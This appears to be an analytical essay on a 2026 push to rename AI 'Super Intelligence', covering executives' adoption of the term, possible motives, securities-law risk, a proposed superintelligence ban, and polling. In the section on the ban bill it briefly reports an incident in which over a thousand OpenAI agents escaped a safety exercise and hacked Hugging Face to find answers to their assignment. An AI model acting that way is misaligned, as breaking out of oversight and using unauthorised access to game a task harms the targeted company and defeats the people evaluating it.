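On the morning of 22 October, Yahoo Finance posted on X that Microsoft, Meta and IBM had "all ditched AI for SI" in their earnings releases that week. The post was mostly wrong, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft, Meta, and IBM swap "AI" for "SI"* (2026) repeated it and called the change "a coordinated shift". If three such large companies really had dropped "AI" in the same week, a common cause would be very likely.

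Microsoft did not release earnings that week. It reported on 28 October, six days after the post, and 문 found that it kept "AI" in its results. The "SI" wording that 문 describes comes from the shareholder letter, which Yahoo Finance may have mistaken for an earnings release.

Meta published a release that week that used its own phrase, "personal superintelligence". A reader who first saw the phrase there could easily have mistaken it for Trump's term.

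IBM is the best of the three examples. In its release of 21 October, IBM (2026) said its clients "are now deploying Super Intelligence in ways that transform entire operating models". IBM used Trump's spelling, with two capitalised words, and his meaning, since it was describing software that its clients already run. But IBM still used the term "AI" as well. *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) quotes Krishna telling analysts on the same day that "Enterprise AI is entering its next phase".

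One company added the new term to a release, one put it in a different document, and one already had its own word, so coordination seems unlikely. But IBM and Microsoft both used the president's word in text written for the public and the ordinary word when talking to analysts, as one would expect of companies that wanted Washington to notice the new term but hadn't changed how they talk about their business.

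### The "enemy" post

The best evidence of pressure is Trump's Truth Social post of 8 October. He said the White House considers anyone who uses "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the "highly accepted new and more accurate term" to be "THE ENEMY!"

He didn't say what would happen to the enemy, and Scribner notes that the order sets no penalty for using the old term. The White House was still using "AI" on its own websites that day. But when an Axios reporter asked a government chatbot about AI, it replied that the executive branch uses Super Intelligence, "not the older term you used".

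The post may well have influenced some people. Benioff announced SIForce a few hours later, according to InternetUA's *Керівники технокомпаній підтримали пропозицію Трампа називати ШІ «суперінтелектом»* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a report in The Verge. Nadella's blog post followed after two days and IBM's release after thirteen. Benioff could have been planning the new name already, but the short gap suggests that the post influenced him.

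Other executives don't fit this pattern, because Musk and Huang started using the term before the post, and Pichai and Jassy kept saying "AI" on their calls after it. If Trump regarded Google as an enemy for saying "AI", his officials didn't act like it, since they were still agreeing deadlines with the company under the accord in December. Altman's last known post with "AI" came two days before the threat, so it doesn't show that he defied it.

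So pressure could only have worked on Musk in advance, if he suspected that Trump would mind him keeping the old word. Executives had some reason to suspect this, because Trump had renamed things before.

### The Gulf of America

One person who spoke to Axios about the new name compared it to the Gulf of America. In January 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to use that name for the Gulf of Mexico. Like the order of September 2026, that order didn't cover companies. Lawler writes that many oil executives, though not all, adopted the name anyway, both internally and externally. Chevron used it in an earnings release within two weeks.

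Oil companies need federal leases to drill in the American waters of the Gulf, so they had an obvious reason to be polite, even without a lunch or an accord. Refusing the new name also carried a visible risk. The White House shut Associated Press journalists out of the Oval Office and other events after the agency kept "Gulf of Mexico" in its reporting.

The precedent makes it more likely that technology executives would adopt a new name once Trump had announced it, whether or not they had attended the lunch. But the parallel isn't exact, because both names for the gulf refer to the same water, and an oil company can switch between them without confusing anyone about where its wells are. "Superintelligence" already meant something else in the technology industry, so a chief executive who uses it for existing products may mislead investors about what the company has built. He therefore has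 more reason to keep saying "AI" on an earnings call than an oil executive had to keep saying "Gulf of Mexico".

### Goodwill

Siegler calls the new term a test of loyalty and argues that executives have "little choice" but to pass it, because Trump could otherwise retaliate against their companies. Siegler's example is Tim Cook, who had courted Trump for years as head of Apple. After Cook skipped one overseas trip with the president, Trump said he had "a little problem with Tim Cook". Cook later gave him a golden gift in the Oval Office.

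This shows that Trump notices small slights and that executives work to make up for them. But Cook had turned down an invitation, so his experience gives executives more reason to attend a lunch than to change their vocabulary afterwards. "Little choice" is also too strong, because Pichai and Jassy kept saying "AI" even though Google and Amazon sell computing services to the government.

Representatives of AI companies, speaking anonymously, gave Axios a more modest account. Some said their companies broadly supported the new name and planned to use "SI" when meeting the president and working with the federal government. Others didn't expect the term to catch on outside those settings.

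This account fits several of the cases fairly well. Musk corrected himself with Trump nearby. Nadella wrote "Super Intelligence" in a post about safety policy, which officials might read, but said "AI" to analysts. The account doesn't explain why Benioff renamed a product that he sells to businesses, or why Musk's companies put "SI" into their financial reports and the names of their units, which was much more than courtesy to the government required.

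He may have had more to be grateful for. Duprey (2026), in *Gang of 3*, wrote on 17 September that Musk, Zuckerberg and Huang had each reportedly spoken to Trump the week before and persuaded him to back away from a federal oversight body for AI, an idea suggested by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The industry-funded body would have tested frontier models before release and was modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The three men argued that it would entrench OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Duprey, writing for an investment site, was passing on someone else's report, so the details deserve some caution.

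If the calls took place, all three men could reach Trump about AI without the lunch, and they had just got something valuable from him. Meta alone was planning capital spending of $130 billion to $145 billion for the year, so a rule that delayed its models could have been very expensive. Using the president's new word would have been an easy way to thank him, or to make sure he took their next call.

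The calls also fit the behaviour of the six signers better than the lunch does. Musk and Huang reportedly phoned Trump, and both adopted "SI". Pichai, Altman and Amodei run the companies that the callers expected to benefit from the oversight body, and none of the three is on record as adopting "SI". Zuckerberg is the exception, since he reportedly called too but doesn't seem to have adopted the abbreviation. He may have felt no need to, because his own phrase already sounded like Trump's.

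Six people are too few to establish much, and Huang had separate reasons to agree with Trump. InternetUA notes that he shared Trump's view that people exaggerate the dangers of AI, and that he had a lot to lose if their relations soured. Still, agreeing with Trump about regulation seems to predict who says "SI" better than attending the lunch does.

Siegler also points out that Musk posted his praise for the new term shortly before Trump awarded him a national medal. The post probably didn't earn him the medal, because the White House would normally choose recipients earlier. But the timing does suggest that the two men were on good terms that week and that Musk didn't want to spoil that.

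### A better image for AI

Executives may also have liked the name for their own reasons. Lawler reports that leaders in Washington and Silicon Valley feared a public backlash against AI and data centers would hold the technology back. Jeff Bezos, who most likely missed the lunch, told Fox News that he liked "SI" because "artificial" isn't flattering and "nobody wants an artificial sweetener". Huang's term "super intelligence factories" is an attempt to make data centers sound better at a time when many towns didn't want them.

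This motive was surely real, but it can't explain much alone. All the big AI companies want the public to think better of AI, including Google and Amazon, whose chief executives kept the old word. The companies had also worried about AI's reputation before September without calling their existing products superintelligence.

Trump may have made it easier for companies to act on the wish for a new name. A company that renamed its technology on its own would have left customers wondering what the new product was. Once the president had announced the name and a few large companies had adopted it, the change needed much less explaining. So a chief executive could have welcomed the name because it helped AI's image, but still needed Trump to go first.

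The wish for a better image also makes more sense as a reason to use the term for product names and data centers, which the public sees, than on an earnings call, where the audience has already put money into AI.

### If there had been no lunch

If Trump had given his UN speech and signed the order but cancelled the lunch, Musk would very probably still have made the same change, perhaps a few days later. Benioff wasn't at the lunch and renamed a product anyway. Musk had closer ties to Trump than Benioff did, and his unit's new name differed from the old one by a single letter. The lunch may have given him an early chance to practise using the new term.

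If Trump had never turned against the word "artificial", Musk would almost certainly have kept the name he chose in July, and Tesla would have gone on writing "AI" in its reports. Trump's campaign against the word therefore caused Musk's change, though the lunch probably made little difference.

Musk most likely went along to win Trump's goodwill, since he had a great deal to gain from Trump and acted before Trump threatened anyone. He may also have meant it when he said that "SI" was better. People often come to like a word that is useful to them, and outsiders can't tell the two motives apart.

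Zuckerberg would have talked about personal superintelligence in October even without the lunch or Trump's campaign. At most, they could have changed a few words in Meta's release.

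## Arguments for and against the new name

"Super Intelligence" could be a better name than "artificial intelligence" even if executives adopted it to please Trump. Its supporters say that the old name is unflattering and inaccurate, and that the technology is now good enough to deserve a grander one. They have a point about "artificial", which has bothered people in the field for decades. But "superintelligence" already had a different meaning, and some members of Congress want to ban superintelligence in that earlier sense.

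### "It sounds fake"

Trump's reasons have shifted a little. On 19 September, while still polling his followers, he called "artificial intelligence" an "inaccurate" term, according to Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026). Three days later he told the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. On the day of the lunch, Lawler reports, he called it "a fake word" and said it made the technology sound like a hoax. By late November he was again arguing that the term was inaccurate, writing "It's SUPER, not Artificial!" in a post that Talking Points Memo's *Trump’s Orwellian Effort To Force A ‘Mandatory’ AI Rebrand* (2026) quotes.

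The claim about accuracy is weak. "Artificial" can mean "made by people", as in artificial light, or "imitation", as in artificial flowers. The old name is correct in the first sense, since people made these systems. Trump hears the second sense, and he isn't the first to find the phrase awkward. eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, quotes Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, who wrote in 1969 that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it".

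The claim about how the word sounds is more plausible, but it matters only if people think AI is fake, and few seem to. In July 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,110 American citizens to compare AI with humans. 44% said AI was better at answering questions that need factual knowledge, and 18% said it was worse. Lawler observes that most Americans already agree with Trump that AI is not a hoax, and that this is why it worries them.

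A new name that makes the technology sound more powerful could therefore make the worry worse. Jean-Pierre Dube, a marketing professor at the University of Chicago, told AFP that if "artificial" already encourages fear, "super" seems "far more worrisome". A supporter could reply that "super" is a cheerful word that people know from superheroes and supermarkets. Dube was giving a professional opinion and had no data on this name, so the reply might be right. But the name is a risky way to calm people who already fear the technology's power.

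### Artificial sweetener

Bezos made a more modest argument when he compared the old name to artificial sweetener and, in the remarks that Pearl quotes, to "artificial flavoring". He is right that sellers avoid the word "artificial". Many people want artificial sweeteners and buy them every day in diet drinks, but the can usually has "zero sugar" in large letters and the name of the sweetener in small ones.

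His argument supports dropping "artificial" but not adopting "super". "Machine intelligence" would also remove the unflattering word and, unlike "super intelligence", wouldn't imply anything about how clever the machine is.

Bezos could answer that "machine intelligence" is dull and that nobody would have repeated it. That's probably true, and the publicity had some value for the industry. But Dube called it "wishful thinking" to expect a name that "mischaracterises the technology" to turn public sentiment around.

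### Systems that outdo experts

The best argument for the name is that the technology has changed. Trump's order says the government's vocabulary should reflect what the technology can do. Frontier models now outperform specialists at some tasks specialists care about, such as proving theorems. Someone who has watched a model solve a problem she worked on for years may well think "super" is fair.

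The problem with the SI label is that it also covers software that doesn't outperform anyone. The public isn't clearly convinced that even the best systems deserve it. In YouGov's July poll, 33% thought AI was better than humans at complex reasoning and 28% thought it was worse, while 25% thought it was better at creativity and 37% thought it was worse. These laypeople's impressions may lag behind what the models can do, but Tom's Guide still has good reason to ask for evidence before anyone accepts the new name.

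A supporter might reply that a category can take its name from its best members. People accept the word "supermarket" for small shops and "smartphone" for phones with limited abilities. This is a good reply to the complaint about spam filters, but it doesn't address the objection that "super intelligence" already had a meaning. The Cornell historian Ronald Kline told AFP that the term "means going beyond human intelligence", whereas "supermarket" had no earlier meaning for shoppers to confuse with the new one.

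Progress in AI is also an argument against the new name. As systems improve, people have more need for a word for one that has surpassed the best humans at nearly everything. If a company builds such a system in 2028, officials will already be using "super intelligence" to describe their fraud detectors.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026, nineteen days before Trump's UN speech, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, describes a permanent ban on developing or deploying superintelligent AI and a pause on advanced AI until a federal regulator has set safety rules. Its stated aim is to stop companies from building "machines humans cannot control". According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent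 AI* (2026), the sponsors cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment.

The bill has not become law, but its penalties show why the definition matters. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, lists up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which presumably means dissolving them. A new cabinet-level agency would supervise the destruction of any artificial superintelligence.

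According to the summary, an AI system counts as artificial superintelligence if its abilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A system also counts if it can plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing the US government.

This sets a much higher bar than the order, which has no performance test at all. But it's lower than Bostrom's, because matching humans is enough and "a broad range" is less than "virtually all". The summary also doesn't say which humans the system has to match. Compared with a typical adult, a frontier model of late 2026 arguably matches or exceeds human performance over a broad range already. Compared with the best expert in each field, it doesn't. Here is how the three definitions sort some familiar examples:

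| System | "Super Intelligence" in the order | "Artificial Superintelligence" in the bill's summary | Bostrom's "superintelligence" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benefits agency's fraud model | Yes | No | No |
| A chess engine | Yes | No | No |
| A frontier model of late 2026 | Yes | Arguably | Probably not |
| An intellect far better than humans at nearly everything | Almost certainly | Yes | Yes |

The order borrows a legal definition that covers systems working towards objectives set by people. A machine that had begun to choose its own objectives might fall outside that definition, so a lawyer could argue that the most alarming kind of superintelligence doesn't count as Super Intelligence under the order. The argument would probably fail, because people would have given the machine some objective to begin with.

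Some of this confusion predates Trump's announcement of the new name. Sanders and Casar had already stretched the word to cover something close to what the industry calls AGI. But their definition applies only to a dangerous minority of systems, while the order gives nearly the same name to all of them.

### What a voter, a legislator and a court would understand

The confusion would probably do the most harm among voters, who rarely see a definition. Suppose a pollster asks a voter whether Congress should ban superintelligence. She may say no if she learned the word from federal websites and thinks of the software that checks her tax return, but yes if she learned it from Hinton or Bostrom and thinks of a machine nobody can switch off. Her views on the two systems might be the same in both cases, but the pollster would record opposite answers.

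Campaigners on both sides rely on opinion polls. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues that Americans want superhuman AI regulated or prohibited. It cites a YouGov poll from March 2025 in which 37% of adults were concerned that AI could end the human race. Warnings about that outcome will be harder to convey if "super intelligence" comes to mean a tool that sorts the mail, because people who have used it for years without incident could reasonably wonder why anyone is worried.

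One reply is that people cope with ambiguous words all the time. "Drug" covers both aspirin and heroin, and hardly anyone thinks a politician who promises to fight drugs means aspirin. But people have had a long time to learn that distinction, and they know both kinds of drug from experience or from hearing a lot about them. Nobody has encountered a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, so for now most of what the public knows about it comes from the name.

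A legislator is less likely to be misled by the name, because she votes on a text that defines its terms and has staff to read it. The name could still confuse the debate. An opponent of the ban could say that it would outlaw the SI that finds tumours in hospital scans. A supporter could cite the order's "new era of Super Intelligence" as an official admission that the thing they want to ban has arrived. Both would be confusing the order's term with the bill's. If Congress passed both this bill and the definition Kratsios was told to draft, federal law could promote Super Intelligence while threatening people with 20 years in prison for building Artificial Superintelligence.

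Courts should have the least difficulty with the new name, because when a statute defines a term, judges apply that definition, whatever the word means elsewhere. The name a company gave its system would neither exempt it from the ban nor be enough to convict it.

In November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under California's unfair competition law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists the SpaceX defendants as SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC and SpaceX Super Intelligence Corp., but calls the technology "artificial intelligence" throughout its opening account of the facts. A judge is unlikely to treat these names as evidence of what the companies' models can do.

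Judges would have more trouble with a contract or state law that used "superintelligence" without defining it. They would look for the word's ordinary meaning, and a lawyer arguing for a broad reading could now cite the president's order as an example of broad use.

### Whether "SI" could mislead investors

A company that calls its software Super Intelligence might also mislead shareholders. American securities law forbids false or misleading statements about anything a reasonable investor would consider important, but courts usually excuse vague boasting, reasoning that investors know to discount it.

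The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has applied this law to exaggerated claims about AI, known as AI washing. In March 2024 it brought its first such cases, against the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions. Fortune (2026) reports that regulators accused the firms of promoting AI-driven investing they couldn't substantiate, and that one had called itself "the first regulated AI financial advisor". The firms settled for a combined $400,000. Private investors have sued more often. Fortune counts 51 AI-related securities class actions in five years, most of which included allegations that a company had overstated its AI.

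The law firm Quinn Emanuel sees a familiar pattern in the SEC's cases. A company says its technology can do something it can't do, or can do only by undisclosed means, such as people doing the work by hand. The SEC treats that as fraud whatever the technology is. On this view, the label matters only if it implies a claim about capability.

Tesla's filing is a mild case. An investor who compared its recurring phrase about future profits with last year's version could see that only the abbreviation had changed, and the phrase does not describe how intelligent the software is. A lawsuit over that phrase alone would almost certainly fail.

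IBM took slightly more risk when it wrote that clients "are now deploying Super Intelligence". The claim is true but unremarkable in the order's sense of the term, and false in the technical sense, since nobody has a superintelligence to deploy. IBM could say that everyone who follows the industry knew about the order by October, and that no sensible investor thought the company had built something more intelligent than humans. That defence would probably be enough, though a small shareholder who doesn't follow Washington might have understood the claim differently.

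The risk would be greater for a company that used the word in both senses. If a firm had told investors for a year that superintelligence was its long-term goal, and then announced that it had "shipped SI to ten million customers", investors could think it had reached that goal when it had only renamed a chatbot. Meta comes closest to this position because its stated ambition has nearly the same name, but it has so far kept the two separate. A company could remove most of the risk with one sentence in a filing stating that "SI" means artificial intelligence as federal law defines it.

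There is little legal authority on the label itself yet. The Wiley alert *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* warns about diverging vocabularies, which is a related problem but not a theory of fraud. Companies have reason to be careful with either term. According to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, the SEC's enforcement chief has said that its lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

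### If the SEC required the name

On 28 November, annoyed that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial", Trump wrote that SEC chairman Paul Atkins "will soon be making that term mandatory", meaning Super Intelligence. Talking Points Memo, citing Bloomberg, reports two ways the agency might try to do this. It could open inquiries into companies that don't adopt the new term, or it could use its power to define terms and argue that companies that use other words are misleading investors. The SEC would then be treating "AI", a term investors have understood for years, as misleading.

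Faisal (2026) reports in *Trump Says SEC Will Make 'Super Intelligence' Mandatory in Place of 'AI'* that the SEC had issued no rule, guidance or statement on the subject by that evening. Faisal expects that a binding requirement would need a formal rulemaking, with public comment and an analysis of costs and benefits, and could face a First Amendment challenge over compelled speech. Companies would have to revise years of standard wording, and investors would get a less precise term.

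An SEC mandate wouldn't have applied to Bream, because the SEC doesn't regulate broadcasters. She kept saying "AI" on air the next day. Her colleague Brit Hume wrote that Trump was free to call it Super Intelligence, that the rest of the country was free not to, and that "no government agency can make any name for it mandatory". That overstates the law, since agencies do require particular words on food labels and in financial statements. But those rules usually exist to make things clearer to buyers, and a mandate for the new name would be hard to defend on that ground.

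The SEC has adopted the name, although Faisal notes that the order didn't cover independent regulators. Its examination priorities for 2027, published on 23 October, use "super intelligence (SI)" throughout. Bulusu (2026) reported on 10 November, in *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*, that Atkins had used the term for technology in financial markets. On 3 December the agency published a statement by its chief accountant on the responsible use of super intelligence in financial reporting. The statement is subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026).

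This makes the SEC less likely to accuse a company of fraud for writing "SI", since the company could point to the agency's own documents. The protection is only partial, because shareholders can sue without the agency's agreement.

### Whether the name changes anyone's mind

Most of the supporters' case depends on the new name improving people's opinion of the technology, and there is very little evidence on whether it would. Reporters most often cite a YouGov poll from the week of the lunch. Lawler reports that 53% of respondents chose "artificial intelligence" as the better term for the technology and 9% chose "super intelligence". The other 38% presumably preferred something else, saw no difference or weren't sure.

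The new name's heavy defeat was predictable. People had been saying "AI" for years and had known the alternative for about a week, so many of them may have picked the familiar word. Trump's own polling was flawed in the other direction. AFP reports that "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" among his followers on Truth Social, but that doesn't show that anyone wanted to replace the old name.

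There seems to be no later poll on the name itself, but two months of presidential effort don't appear to have changed people's habits much. The CNN analyst Harry Enten said at the end of November that Google searches over the past month had favoured "artificial intelligence" in all 50 states, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ Push Trails ‘Artificial Intelligence’ Searches* (2026). Searches don't measure what people think of the technology, and someone who had come to love SI might still search for "artificial intelligence" because more pages use that term.

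Opinion of Trump's handling of AI has stayed poor. A Quinnipiac University poll that AFP cited in early October found 25% of voters satisfied with his approach and 58% dissatisfied. Enten's figure in late November was 30% approval. The five-point difference is not good evidence that the new name helped, because satisfaction and approval are different measures and a lot else happened in between.

To test whether the name has an effect, researchers have to describe the same technology to different people under different names and compare the answers, which none of these polls did. A team led by the psychologist Markus Langer did this with older terms in *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2022). In two experiments with a total of about 1,000 people, the choice of term affected how complex people thought a decision-making system was and how they evaluated it, including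 how much they trusted it. The experiments predate Trump's name for the technology, so they did not include it.

A name can also change one party's opinions more than the other's. In a survey experiment that Jonathan Schuldt and two co-authors published in 2011, 44% of Republicans agreed that "global warming" was real, but 60% agreed when the question said "climate change". Democrats gave nearly the same answer to both. "Super intelligence" might divide people more sharply, because people know who chose it. YouGov found in July that Republicans already expected more good from AI than Democrats did. The name could please Republicans and irritate Democrats, leaving average opinion unchanged.

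A survey could cheaply test whether the new name changes public opinion. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 American adults, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. A survey of that size could ask half the sample about "artificial intelligence" and the other half about "super intelligence". A gap of about 4.4 points or more between the halves would be unlikely to arise by chance. The most useful question would be whether Congress should ban the technology, because the new name could help or hurt the industry most by changing opinion on a ban.
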